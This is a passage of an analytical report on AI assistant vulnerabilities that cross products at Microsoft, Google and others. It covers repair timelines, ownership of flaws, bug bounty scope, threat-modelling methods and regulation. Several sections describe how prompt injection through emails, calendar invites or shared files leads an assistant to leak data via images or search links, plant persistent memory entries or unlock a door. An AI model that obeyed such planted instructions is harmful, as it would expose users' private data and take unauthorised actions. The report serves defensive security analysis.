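3. In 2022 Microsoft's mail engineers switched to the combined list of keys. They assumed that the library made both checks, so they didn't add the second one.

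The library's maintainers could say they had documented the requirement, and the mail engineers could say they had used the official library. The library verified signatures correctly, so a test of the library alone could have passed. Neither team's code included the necessary check, so the combined system accepted a genuine signature from the wrong kind of key.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of government and industry experts, investigated the breach and reported in 2024. Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024) quotes its conclusion that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". The Board described a series of avoidable errors. For example, Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer keys by hand after an outage in 2021, although it had no automatic system to do it. When the Board reported, Microsoft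 still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

The Board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate, which is a much broader explanation than a misunderstanding between two teams. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, writes in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that a root cause was operational and strategic decisions that gave security too low a priority. If he is right, putting one team in charge of both systems wouldn't have been enough unless the company also gave that team time to do the work.

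### Repair times

No comparable inquiry has examined an AI assistant, so the main evidence about AI products comes from the dates in vulnerability reports. Six cases have enough public information to compare, although the records have gaps. The date of the original SearchLeak report is not public, and Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* says only that Microsoft fixed the flaw in early June 2026. The dates for CoSnitch come from the United Nations University (UNU). TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives Microsoft's classification of EchoLeak.

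| Flaw | Reported | First known classification | Repaired | Products known to have changed | Source for dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | AI command injection, critical | May 2025, after a first attempt in April | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Reddy and Gujral |
| GeminiJack | June 2025 | Not public | By December 8, 2025 | Gemini Enterprise, Vertex AI Search | Infosecurity Magazine |
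| Google API keys | November 21, 2025 | Intended behaviour | In stages, December 2025 to June 2026 | Gemini API, AI Studio, Cloud Console | Leon; Google for 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Not public | Command injection, critical | Early June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Daily Security Review |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | Severity score of 8.8 | August 18, 2026 | Consumer version of Copilot | UNU |
| ReLeak | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | Code flaw scored 7.4; others not public | Code: September 17; files: November 11; images: November 15 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Faisal |

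The one direct statement about what happened inside Microsoft with EchoLeak comes from Adir Gruss of Aim Security. He told Goldman (2025) that the repair had taken unusually long, partly because the problem was so new, and that it took time to involve the right Microsoft teams and explain it to them. This supports the claim that such flaws have no obvious owner. However, Gruss was describing Microsoft from the outside, and a new kind of flaw would take time to explain even if one team owned everything.

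ReLeak allows a more useful comparison, because the same researchers reported three flaws in the same assistant within about three weeks. One flaw let data out directly through the code sandbox, while the other two depended on Bing and on the background processing of saved files. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw 28 to 50 days after receiving the report, a range that reflects uncertainty about which flaw Cato reported on which day. The other two fixes took 83 to 109 days.

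The longer repairs may have taken more time because they required coordination across several products, but three flaws are a very small sample. Microsoft may instead have dealt with the sandbox first because it considered that flaw more serious, or because blocking a sandbox's network traffic is easier than changing an image search that many people use.

CoSnitch affected only the consumer version of Copilot, according to UNU, yet it took about eight months to repair, longer than any other Microsoft flaw in the table with a known report date. A flaw can evidently remain open for a long time even when only one assistant needs repair.

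With GeminiJack, the delay was instead in acknowledging the report. Noma reported the flaw the day it was discovered in June 2025, but Google didn't confirm receipt until August, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The report may have passed between the teams for Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, or it may have waited in a queue. The disclosure timelines don't show how often a report changed hands, which would be much better evidence than the number of days.

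Varonis told Microsoft about Reprompt in August 2025, according to The Next Web, about five months before the January repair. The same technique also worked on the business version of Copilot, so it seems that nobody had applied the lesson from one Copilot to the other. This evidence is weaker because the date of the SearchLeak report is not public, and Varonis could have sent it before Microsoft finished the January repair.

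Flaws with several parts, such as SearchLeak, fit poorly into the usual categories. Microsoft first filed SearchLeak under command injection. According to the security company Penligent, the US vulnerability database later described it as missing authentication for a critical function. An engineer reading either label would look for one defect, but the attack needed three, one of them in Bing. An engineer responsible for Bing who searched the database for flaws in image search probably wouldn't find SearchLeak.

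### How Google changed its mind about the API keys

The API key case has the most detailed public record of a company deciding whether a flaw was its responsibility. Leon reported in November 2025 that old, public Google keys also worked for Gemini, and he published the dates of Google's answers.

- **November 21, 2025:** Truffle Security submitted the report to Google's vulnerability disclosure programme.
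- **November 25:** Google decided that the behaviour was intended. Truffle Security objected.
- **December 1:** After Truffle Security sent examples of Google's own exposed keys, including some on product websites, the report began to receive attention inside the company.
- **December 2:** Google changed the classification from "Customer Issue" to "Bug" and raised the severity. It said the product team was considering a repair, and asked for the full list of 2,863 keys.
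- **December 12:** Google shared its plan. It had started to block exposed keys from Gemini, and promised to deal with the root cause before Truffle Security published.
- **January 13, 2026:** Google classified the flaw as "Single-Service Privilege Escalation, READ", in Tier 1.
- **February 2:** Google confirmed that it was still working on the root cause.
- **February 19:** The 90-day period that Truffle Security had allowed before publication ended.

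The first answer makes sense if we consider the two products separately. A published Maps key wasn't a flaw in Maps, and Gemini worked as designed when it accepted a valid key. The flaw became apparent only when someone asked whether both designs could be right for the same key.

The label "Customer Issue" also placed responsibility on customers, since it implied that they should have restricted their keys. The examples of Google's own keys seem to have changed that view, although they added little to the technical argument.

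The case also offers some evidence that someone does take responsibility. Google corrected its classification within seven days of the first answer, and it began protecting the owners of known keys before it had designed a lasting fix. Gemini did not reject every unrestricted key until June 19, 2026, 210 days after the report. Part of that delay is understandable, because an immediate ban would have broken applications whose owners had never heard of the problem.

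### What reward programmes pay for

Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay researchers who report flaws. The rules of these programmes affect which flaws people look for and show how a company divides responsibility. If one rule covers "flaws in the mail service" and another covers "flaws in the model", neither may cover an attack that needs both.

Google used to exclude many such flaws from what it counted as vulnerabilities. *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation* (Martin and Yeung, 2024) showed that hidden text in an email could make Gemini display a false security warning with a link chosen by the sender. Hidden text in a presentation could replace Gemini's summary, sometimes even when the user asked Gemini in Google Drive about a different document. Google closed the Gmail and Slides reports as intended behaviour. No private data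 left the account in these tests, so the harm was smaller than in GeminiJack, but the Drive test had already shown that a document shared by one person could change Gemini's answers in another person's account.

Google started a separate reward programme for AI products in October 2025. The programme classifies flaws mainly by their effect. It pays the most for "rogue actions", in which an attack changes something in the victim's account, and the next most for the theft of sensitive data. One of Google's examples is a planted instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door. The calendar attack on household devices fits this description well, and a researcher wouldn't have to prove that the calendar or Google Home was faulty on its own.

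Google's rules still separate some products. Rewards are largest for a group that includes Search, the Gemini app and Gmail, while Google Cloud has its own programme. So someone has to decide which product counts when an attack starts in one group and does its damage in another. The API key flaw, for example, went to the Cloud team.

In December 2025, Microsoft announced that it would broaden its rewards to cover any critical flaw that directly affects its online services, even if the product had no reward programme of its own or the faulty code belonged to another company. A researcher who finds an attack path through Copilot and Bing no longer has to establish which product's rules apply.

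The "critical" rating still matters because it depends on whether Microsoft assesses the attack path as a whole. Varonis notes that each of SearchLeak's weaknesses "might seem manageable" individually. If three teams had each assessed one weakness, each team might have given its own a low priority.

OpenAI separated flaws in the model from flaws in the platform when it ruled Wang and colleagues' report on ChatGPT apps out of scope for payment, although the attack depended on both. The ruling doesn't mean that OpenAI ignored the problem, but it gives researchers less reason to look for similar flaws.

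### Evidence of central ownership

All three companies have people whose work covers more than one product, so it is too strong to say that no team is responsible for flaws between products. Since 2018, Microsoft has had a dedicated AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. By January 2025 it had tested more than 100 generative AI products. Google announced a similar team in 2023 and also keeps a single catalogue of attacks on Workspace.

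Microsoft also handles vulnerability reports centrally. Johann Rehberger found a series of flaws in both the business and consumer versions of Copilot. According to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Microsoft's Security Response Center, which receives reports for the whole company, gave them a single identifier, and Microsoft fixed them. According to PointGuard AI's *Three Copilot CVEs Land in One Patch Tuesday*, Microsoft published three critical flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot and the Edge browser's Copilot Chat on the same day in May 2026, after all three had been fixed. The single identifier is better evidence of central handling, because publishing on the same day takes little coordination.

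After the 2023 email theft, Microsoft also changed who is responsible for security. Its Secure Future Initiative, which began that November, led to a council of deputy security chiefs responsible for its main engineering divisions. Joyce writes that he has seen Microsoft make a significant effort to remove outdated technology and improve its basic security. These changes address the Board's criticism of priorities as well as the gaps between teams, but ReLeak shows that they didn't prevent every flaw that affects several products.

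A response centre usually gets involved after someone finds a flaw. It can send a report to the right engineers, but it doesn't necessarily decide whether a new Copilot feature may use Bing or whether a mail connector is safe to release. The fix for GeminiJack separated two Google products, so somebody must have had the authority to change both. It is much less clear whether anyone with that authority had examined the connection before Noma reported the flaw.

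It is therefore more accurate to say that responsibility for a path between products often becomes clear late. This fits the API key case, what Gruss said about EchoLeak, and the signing-key breach. It is still an inference, because the public record consists almost entirely of failures. If a central team at Google or Microsoft stopped a dangerous connection before release, there would probably be no vulnerability report.

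### What is left to customers

Cloud vendors normally divide security duties with their customers. The vendor protects the service, and the customer decides who may use it and with what data. An AI assistant makes this division harder to apply, because a customer's ordinary choice can create a path between products that only the vendor can see.

A Gemini Enterprise customer, for example, could have left email out of the assistant's data sources. But customers could not have known that the product shared some workflows with Vertex AI Search, and only Google could correct those workflows or change how Gemini handled instructions in a retrieved document.

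Microsoft's repairs for Copilot likewise needed nothing from customers, but customers may still have to remove what an attacker left behind. Instructions planted in Copilot's memory through CoSnitch survived password changes and sign-outs, and UNU says the only reliable way to remove them was to go through the memory settings by hand. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*, a government alert, tells users to check those settings regularly and disconnect any applications they don't need. Microsoft is better placed to do some of this work, since it could search every account at once for suspicious entries.

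Security companies sometimes recommend steps that customers can't take. After SearchLeak, Varonis told companies that run Copilot to watch for suspicious search links, review content security policies and treat the assistant's unfinished output as untrusted. Copilot customers can watch for the links, but they can't edit the allowlist on Microsoft's page or change when Copilot cleans its answers. The last two recommendations are good advice for a company that builds its own assistant.

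Customers had much more to do about the Google keys. Leon advises them to find every cloud project with Gemini enabled, check whether any keys in those projects are public, starting with the oldest, and replace any that are. In a large company, the web developer who published a key and the colleague who enabled Gemini may work in different departments and never have met. The customer then has the same problem as the vendor, because both employees made reasonable decisions and nobody was responsible for the combination.

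Customers can also notice an attack before the vendor does. Lawfare reports that the State Department gave Microsoft its first warning of the 2023 email theft. The department could see the intrusion because it paid for detailed mail logs that many other customers didn't have. Microsoft later made more of those logs available at no extra charge.

An equivalent log for an assistant would have to show which emails and files went into the context for each answer, and every outside address that the vendor's servers contacted as a result. A company's own network records can't show those addresses. In EchoLeak, those records would have shown an employee's browser loading an image from Microsoft Teams.

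## Whether AI companies analyse threats across all their products

A company can look for paths between its products before an outsider finds one. Engineers do this by building a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong in a system, who could cause it and what prevents it. An ecosystem-wide threat model covers a whole product family and the flows between its products. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have published something about how they analyse threats to AI systems, but none appears to have published an ecosystem-wide threat model.

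### How engineers build a threat model

Adam Shostack, a security engineer who has written a textbook on threat modelling, organises it around four questions: what is the team building, what can go wrong, what will the team do about it, and did it do a good job? In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) treat any document that answers all four as a threat model, whatever its title.

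For the assistant that prepares someone for a meeting, an engineer would take these steps:

1. Draw the data flows. The diagram shows people, outside systems, programs and stores of data, with an arrow for everything that passes between them.
2. Mark the trust boundaries, and note which arrows cross them.
3. List what could go wrong at each crossing.
4. Choose a control for each threat and name somebody who is responsible for it.
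5. Test the controls, and return to the diagram whenever the system changes.

Part of the result might look like this:

| Flow | What could go wrong | Possible control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation to context | An outsider's text steers the model | Label the text untrusted | Assistant team |
| Budget to context | A steered model uses the budget | Ask the user before opening it | Assistant and file-store teams |
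| Context to web search | A query contains words from the budget | Search the web before opening private files | Assistant team |
| Answer to image service to outside site | An image request carries private data out | Stop the service from fetching any address it receives | Unclear |

The last row is the hardest to assign because one team is responsible for the assistant's answers and another runs the image service. The connection between them may have no owner unless someone assigns one. This row is also the easiest to leave out, because few people would think of an image service as part of an office assistant.

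Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to map how the system actually operates, not the simplified version in the design documents. It describes the software that assembles the context as a security boundary in its own right. Microsoft adds that, in the experience of many teams, failures turn up more often where the parts of an AI system meet than at the boundaries people would check first.

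A list of threats is usually too long to deal with all at once, so engineers often rank threats by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft argues that this doesn't work for products used on a huge scale. If people use an assistant a billion times a day, a failure that occurs once in a million uses will occur about 1,000 times a day. Microsoft recommends ranking threats by impact and using likelihood only to choose the response. For example, a human reviewer might handle a rare, severe failure, while a frequent one needs an automatic control.

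### How the methods treat interactions

The best-known method for listing threats is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s. Its name stands for six kinds of threat:

- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else
- tampering with data
- repudiation, or denying an action
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, or gaining rights one shouldn't have

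In a common version of STRIDE, engineers check each element of the diagram for all six types of threat. This can miss a path like EchoLeak. The Teams service that passed the data on held no confidential files, so a reviewer could reasonably have found no risk of disclosure there. The mailbox accepted messages from strangers, which is normal for a mailbox. In another version, engineers check each arrow instead of each element. They would have examined the connection between Copilot's answers and the Teams service, but could still have missed the full path because they check arrows one at a time.

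Agents are also hard to represent in the diagrams. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* points out that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at the same time. One process may treat it as a trusted insider while another should treat it as a possibly malicious outsider. *ASTRIDE* (2025) extends STRIDE with a category for threats to AI agents, and uses AI models to read the architecture diagrams and automate the analysis. This could save a lot of work, but the paper describes the detection as "component-level", so somebody may still have to work out how the threats connect into attack paths.

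#### Attack trees

An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and works backwards. If the goal is to get the budget out of the company, a simple tree could be written as:

leak = (email OR invitation OR shared file) AND (budget in the same context) AND (model follows the instruction) AND (image OR link OR saved file)

Three ways in and three ways out make nine routes. Blocking images closes three of them, while keeping the budget out of any context that contains outside text closes all nine. A list of separate threats wouldn't show this difference.

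Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) combined this approach with STRIDE in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*. They modelled a representative healthcare assistant that can use patients' records and outside tools. They first applied STRIDE to each element of the system, then assigned the threats to eight security boundaries and treated every flow across a boundary as a possible attack. They then joined the threats into trees for three attack goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and disrupting the service.

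Their trees also include defences and the order of events. An attacker must gain a foothold, such as control of the text that reaches the model, before the attack itself can begin. The researchers scored each step using a method based on CVSS, the severity system described earlier, and calculated how adding defences changed the scores. Many threats passed through a few main paths and shared choke points, so a few well-placed controls could block much of the danger. This is encouraging for product families, where the shared assistant is an obvious choke point. But the result comes from a model of one system, and some of the scores rest on assumptions because no catalogued flaw matched the step.

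*MATRA* (2026) also builds attack trees from data flows, starting with the harm that would matter most to a business. The paper acknowledges that its "min-max" rule for combining scores may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. For example, if an attacker has five independent routes, each with a 20% chance of working, a rule that uses only the best route gives 20%, but the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The method has been tried on only one agent, and the paper suggests it may need extending for systems of several communicating agents.

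#### STPA and MAESTRO

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method that Nancy Leveson of MIT developed to deal with accidents in which every component may have worked as designed. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then ask whether it would be unsafe if a command were missing when needed, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time, or continued for too long or too short a time.

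STPA suits composition failures well because it can find unsafe commands even when no component has failed. For example, a command to open a window is correct if the user asked for it but unsafe if a calendar entry led to it. An STPA analyst would ask how Gemini could distinguish the two cases, which is the right question about the calendar attack. However, STPA takes a lot of expert time and doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. It was originally designed to analyse accidents, so analysts also have to account for an attacker who deliberately looks for unsafe commands.

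Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, criticises STRIDE for not explicitly considering interactions between agents. Huang proposes MAESTRO, which divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model, through its data and infrastructure, to the wider ecosystem of agents and business applications. According to its *Overview*, analysts examine each layer and then look for threats that cross layers. This still leaves a gap for a product family, because mail, calendar and search could all sit in the same layer, and a path between them might cross three products without crossing a layer.

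| Method | What analysts examine | How it treats interactions |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Each element or arrow | Finds threats at single points, and somebody else must connect them |
| Attack trees | Steps towards a goal | Show complete paths, but only those the analyst thinks of |
| STPA | Commands and the information behind them | Treats unsafe interaction between working parts as a main cause of harm |
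| MAESTRO | Seven layers of an agent system | Looks for threats across layers, which may not match products |
| ASTRIDE | Diagrams of agent systems | Automates the detection of threats to components |

A company could sensibly analyse a product family by drawing a data-flow diagram, applying STRIDE to each data flow and building attack trees for the worst outcomes. Including every product in the diagram matters more than the choice of method, because analysts can't use any of these methods to find an attack path through a product that is missing from it.

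### Eight products and 512 combinations

Suppose a company reviews each of its eight products separately. If a shared assistant can carry information from any product to any other, there are also 8 × 7 = 56 flows between products, counting email to calendar and calendar to email as two.

A data theft needs an entry point, a source of private data and an exit channel. If any product can fill any of these roles, five products give 5³ = 125 combinations and eight give 8³ = 512. Reviewing each of the eight products separately would cover only the eight combinations in which one product fills all three roles.

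Most of these combinations will be harmless or impossible. A private notes app that accepts nothing from strangers is a poor entry point, and a calculator has no data worth stealing. If four products accept outside text, five hold private data and three can send data out, the number to check falls to 4 × 5 × 3 = 60. At an hour each, an engineer could check these in a week and a half, while all 512 would take about 13 weeks.

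Grouping products by trust level reduces the work further. Three groups give only 3³ = 27 combinations to consider in the first round, after which engineers can examine the dangerous ones more closely. The groups must reflect what the products do. Microsoft's image allowlist for Copilot in effect grouped Microsoft's own sites together as safe destinations, but Teams and Bing belonged in a different group because they had features that would contact outside sites on request.

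New products make it hard to keep the analysis up to date. A ninth product requires one more single-product review but adds 16 possible flows and 217 possible combinations. A team launching a small feature might therefore need to reopen the analysis of products it has never worked on.

These counts can also be too low. Each product counts as one, although Teams, for example, has many features that behave differently. An attacker's text may also be stored in the assistant's memory and take effect later, in which case the place where it is stored adds a fourth role.

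### What each company has made public

The weakest public evidence that a company analyses threats across all its products is its own statement that it does. A published analysis, or its results, is stronger because outsiders can look for gaps. The strongest evidence is an independent check by someone with enough access to find mistakes.

#### Google

Google gives the most detailed account of a continuing process that includes red teams, a reward programme, and a catalogue in which each attack on Workspace has an assigned owner. Google says its human testers base attacks on realistic user profiles and work with product teams on fixes. Its automated testing is meant to "map complex attack paths". Google also invites outside researchers to live hacking events where they can try features before release. These events are one of the few public signs that Google looks for these flaws before customers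 are exposed to them.

Google hasn't published the results of its simulated attacks on Workspace apps. Its published results for Gemini and its design for Chrome's agent are useful, but they don't show whether anyone has analysed Workspace, Chrome, Android, Google Home and Google Cloud together. The calendar attack started in Workspace and reached Google Home, and the API key flaw extended from Maps to Gemini.

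Google and Apple published a threat analysis of their joint COVID exposure notification system, titled "Risks and Mitigations" (cited by Kohnfelder and Shostack). Many objections to the project concerned designs that people had only imagined, and the document gave them the actual design to discuss.

#### Microsoft

Microsoft has made the clearest statements that connections between components matter. In 2026 it extended its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), the security practices its engineers follow when building software, to cover AI. Microsoft explains in a post that ordinary software has clear trust boundaries, but AI systems "collapse these boundaries" by combining data, tools and agents. This makes it harder to limit what data is used for and to enforce sensitivity labels. Yonatan Zunger, Microsoft's deputy chief information security officer for AI, wrote the post, according to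 Technology Record's *Microsoft’s expanded SDL aims to advance ‘trustworthy AI’ as threats evolve*.

The extended SDL covers six areas, which are threat modelling, monitoring, protection of AI memory, agents' identities and permissions, model release, and ways to shut systems down safely. Separate guidance, Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, warns that failures often occur "at integration boundaries rather than in isolated components". It tells teams to document data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions while they are still designing the system. It also suggests judging success by whether the company discovers misuse through its own logs or mainly through reports from users.

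These documents describe sound practices but contain no results. Microsoft doesn't say how many products it has analysed this way, whether one analysis covers Copilot together with Bing and Teams, or what happens if a product fails. ReLeak gives some reason for doubt, since data could still leave Copilot through Bing after the SearchLeak repair. Nobody outside the company can tell whether Microsoft hadn't examined that flow or knew about it and was working on a repair.

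The US Cyber Safety Review Board examined Microsoft's practices after the 2023 email theft. This outside review was unusually thorough, but it covered account security, so it provides no evidence about how Microsoft analyses AI assistants.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's advice to businesses and its warning about the limits of Lockdown Mode show that it recognises the risk from combined capabilities, but it hasn't published an analysis of the combinations it can foresee.

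OpenAI's main publications are system cards for new models and some agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists cards written specifically for ChatGPT Agent and Codex, and documented third-party testing of ChatGPT and Codex. On this evidence, OpenAI reaches all three grades for individual systems. But testing ChatGPT Agent and Codex separately doesn't test what can pass between them, or between ChatGPT and the hundreds of outside apps it can use.

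#### Anthropic

Anthropic publishes the most detailed security results, with separate figures for each kind of work. Staufer and colleagues found information in all eight of their safety categories only for Claude Code, and they list Claude among the three systems with documented third-party testing.

Anthropic has no email service or search engine comparable to Google's or Microsoft's, so many of the important data flows run between Claude and other companies' products. Its results don't include a map of what could happen if text enters through a browser and Claude later uses a connected file store.

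#### Meta

Unlike most of the other companies, Meta has published what it calls a threat model for an AI feature. The document covers only Private Processing, a confidential computing environment for AI features in WhatsApp, and not Meta's whole product family. Kohnfelder and Shostack include it among their examples of good practice.

Meta's Rule of Two, described earlier, is a design rule that could apply to many products, but Meta hasn't published a list of the products that follow it or the exceptions it has allowed.

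| Company | Says it does | Publishes | Outsiders have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Red teams, central catalogue, simulated attacks on several Workspace apps | Results for Gemini, design of Chrome's agent | Individual models and flaws |
| Microsoft | Threat modelling within the SDL, central AI red team | Methods and guidance | Individual flaws, and account security after the 2023 breach |
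| OpenAI | Recognises risks from combined capabilities | System cards for models and some agents | ChatGPT and Codex |
| Anthropic | Tests each major release on several kinds of work | Detailed results for each kind | Claude |
| Meta | Limits on agents' combined powers | Threat model for Private Processing | No known check of its assistant's connections |

The companies' statements come closest to describing work across products. The published results and outside checks are much narrower, and no public entry in the last two columns covers a whole product family.

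### The AI Agent Index

For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues examined public documents about 30 widely used agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and tools for building business agents, and recorded 45 pieces of information about each. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and 23% responded, but only four gave substantive comments.

The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Three of the remaining seven had documented third-party tests. The other four may include cases like HubSpot, which reports a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) but doesn't publish the test's method or results.

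The researchers looked for public information on eight safety fields for each agent and found none for 135 of the 240 fields, or 56%. The missing share was highest for business tools, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants. This is worrying because business tools often connect to confidential mail and documents.

The AI Agent Index entry *Gemini Enterprise* covers a product that has had a serious cross-product flaw, GeminiJack. The entry has "None found" for the types of risk that Google evaluated, its internal safety results and third-party testing. It does list GeminiJack, a prompt injection filter, a reward programme and many security certifications. These certifications usually show that a company follows general security procedures, but they don't show that anyone tested whether an outsider's document could make the assistant send out an employee's mail.

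The researchers searched only public material. They used "None found" when they could find no information there and "None" for a confirmed absence, so "None found" doesn't mean that Google did no testing. They recorded features of the agent, not of the underlying model, so Google's published tests of Gemini 2.5 would not count as tests of Gemini Enterprise. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* dates the information to December 31, 2025, so later publications are missing.

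A company's silence is still weak evidence that it hasn't tested for these threats. Good results help to sell a product, so a company that has them has some reason to publish them. But if competitors publish nothing either, customers can't compare products and the company loses little by staying quiet. It may also have tested thoroughly, found problems and decided to fix them before publishing. Outsiders can use the index to see how little is public, but they can't use it to judge what companies know privately.

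The index describes agents one at a time, so even a complete entry for every agent would include little information about the flows between them.

### What frameworks and laws require

Large AI companies have frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing the most severe risks from their strongest models. These often refer to threat models, usually meaning accounts of how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A company could follow such a framework carefully without checking whether an attack that starts in one product, such as through a calendar invitation, can reach data in another, such as a budget.

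The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public, and to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's general-purpose AI code, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. It concentrates on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its security measures are mainly meant to prevent theft of the model.

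Under the code, providers should consider a model's access to tools and its interactions with other AI systems. This partly covers product integration, but only as a possible source of systemic risk. The code probably wouldn't cover a path that leaked one company's documents through a search engine. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, while Meta declined.

Another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, comes closer to requiring a threat model. Under the Act, most of which applies from late 2027, manufacturers must "include the cybersecurity risk assessment" in a product's technical documentation. They must keep this documentation available for the authorities but don't have to publish it, so Kohnfelder and Shostack go too far in calling the duty "tantamount to requiring" public threat models. Manufacturers must also tell users about "any known or foreseeable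 circumstance" of use or misuse that may create significant cybersecurity risks. However, the law applies to each product separately, and an assistant that runs purely as an online service may not count as a product.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been working on agent security, but its documents are requests, plans and voluntary guidance:

- In August 2025 it proposed sets of security controls for several uses of AI, including single-agent and multi-agent systems, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025).
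- NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked in January how developers could "anticipate, identify, and assess security threats". It also asked about agents' interactions with web services, older systems and other agents.
- In October it published ten practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents, together with two security agencies.
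- In November NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them. It is open for comment until December 18 and is meant to inform later standards.

Two of these documents exclude important parts of the problem. The January request covered agents that can make lasting changes outside their own system, not assistants that retrieve information without acting autonomously. GeminiJack needed only retrieval and an answer containing an image, so it might have fallen outside the request. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent's action. A case in which an agent followed a stranger's hidden instructions would therefore not meet the definition.

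In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the "Five Eyes" countries published guidance on adopting agents. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) summarises the advice, which includes starting with low-risk tasks, giving agents as few permissions as possible, and limiting how far damage can spread. This would help an organisation that buys an assistant, but the buyer can't map flows that only the vendor can see.

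None of these frameworks and laws clearly requires an AI company to analyse the connections between all its products and publish the result. The closest precedent may be medical devices, whose makers in the United States already give regulators threat models as part of the approval process, according to Kohnfelder and Shostack.

### Why companies keep their threat models private

Companies seldom explain publicly why they don't publish a threat model. The reasons usually given come mostly from people who want companies to publish more, and who may not present those reasons at their strongest.

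Kohnfelder and Shostack reject the most common objection to publishing a threat model, which is that it would give attackers a roadmap. They argue that a threat model describes how a company has secured its product, not how to break it. If publishing it would help an attacker, the product probably has a real weakness that the company should fix. A group of experts behind the Threat Modeling Manifesto told the US cybersecurity agency CISA that attackers are "doing just fine without roadmaps". The Copilot disclosures support this view, because researchers found several attack paths without a published threat model.

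However, the objection is stronger for AI assistants than for most software. A company can often fix a conventional flaw completely before publishing anything about it, but this isn't yet possible with prompt injection. An accurate threat model of a product family would therefore list attack paths that the company has made difficult but not impossible. Publishing those paths in full detail could save an attacker months of work.

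Companies also have trade secrets and internal details to protect. Kohnfelder and Shostack recommend removing these and publishing a less detailed version, in which a company could say that a secret method protects against a particular threat without explaining how it works. They compare this to banknotes, which everyone knows contain hidden features for detecting forgeries, though knowing this doesn't tell a forger what the features are.

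Some reasons for not publishing a threat model are less flattering. A company may not have a complete one, or its teams may have written several that contradict one another. Publishing would expose this and could start arguments with customers about design decisions that are hard to change. It could also create legal risk. Kohnfelder and Shostack suggest that a regulator might treat a claim to have dealt with every threat as a promise that the product has no security problems.

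Mavaddat, in *Should We Publish Threat Models?*, favours openness but is not convinced that publication would achieve much until people agree on what a threat model is. Without an agreed definition, a company with a family of products could publish eight separate documents and call the result complete.

Kohnfelder and Shostack think that published threat models of the parts would allow others to understand the security of the whole. But this can't be relied on, because the two systems in McCullough's example were each secure and still leaked when connected. Published threat models would at least reveal the assumptions. If Bing's threat model included the fact that its image search fetches any public address, and Copilot's included the assumption that images from Bing can't carry data to outsiders, a reader could see that the two products weren't safe together.

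A company could also publish the scope of its analysis without listing unfixed weaknesses. It could state which products and types of flow it examined, the date, how many serious problems it found and fixed, and who checked the work. It could show the details to an independent assessor under a confidentiality agreement. Kohnfelder and Shostack consider confidential disclosure less useful than publication, because fewer people can review the analysis, but better than nothing. Confidential disclosure may be the better choice for paths that can't yet be fully closed.
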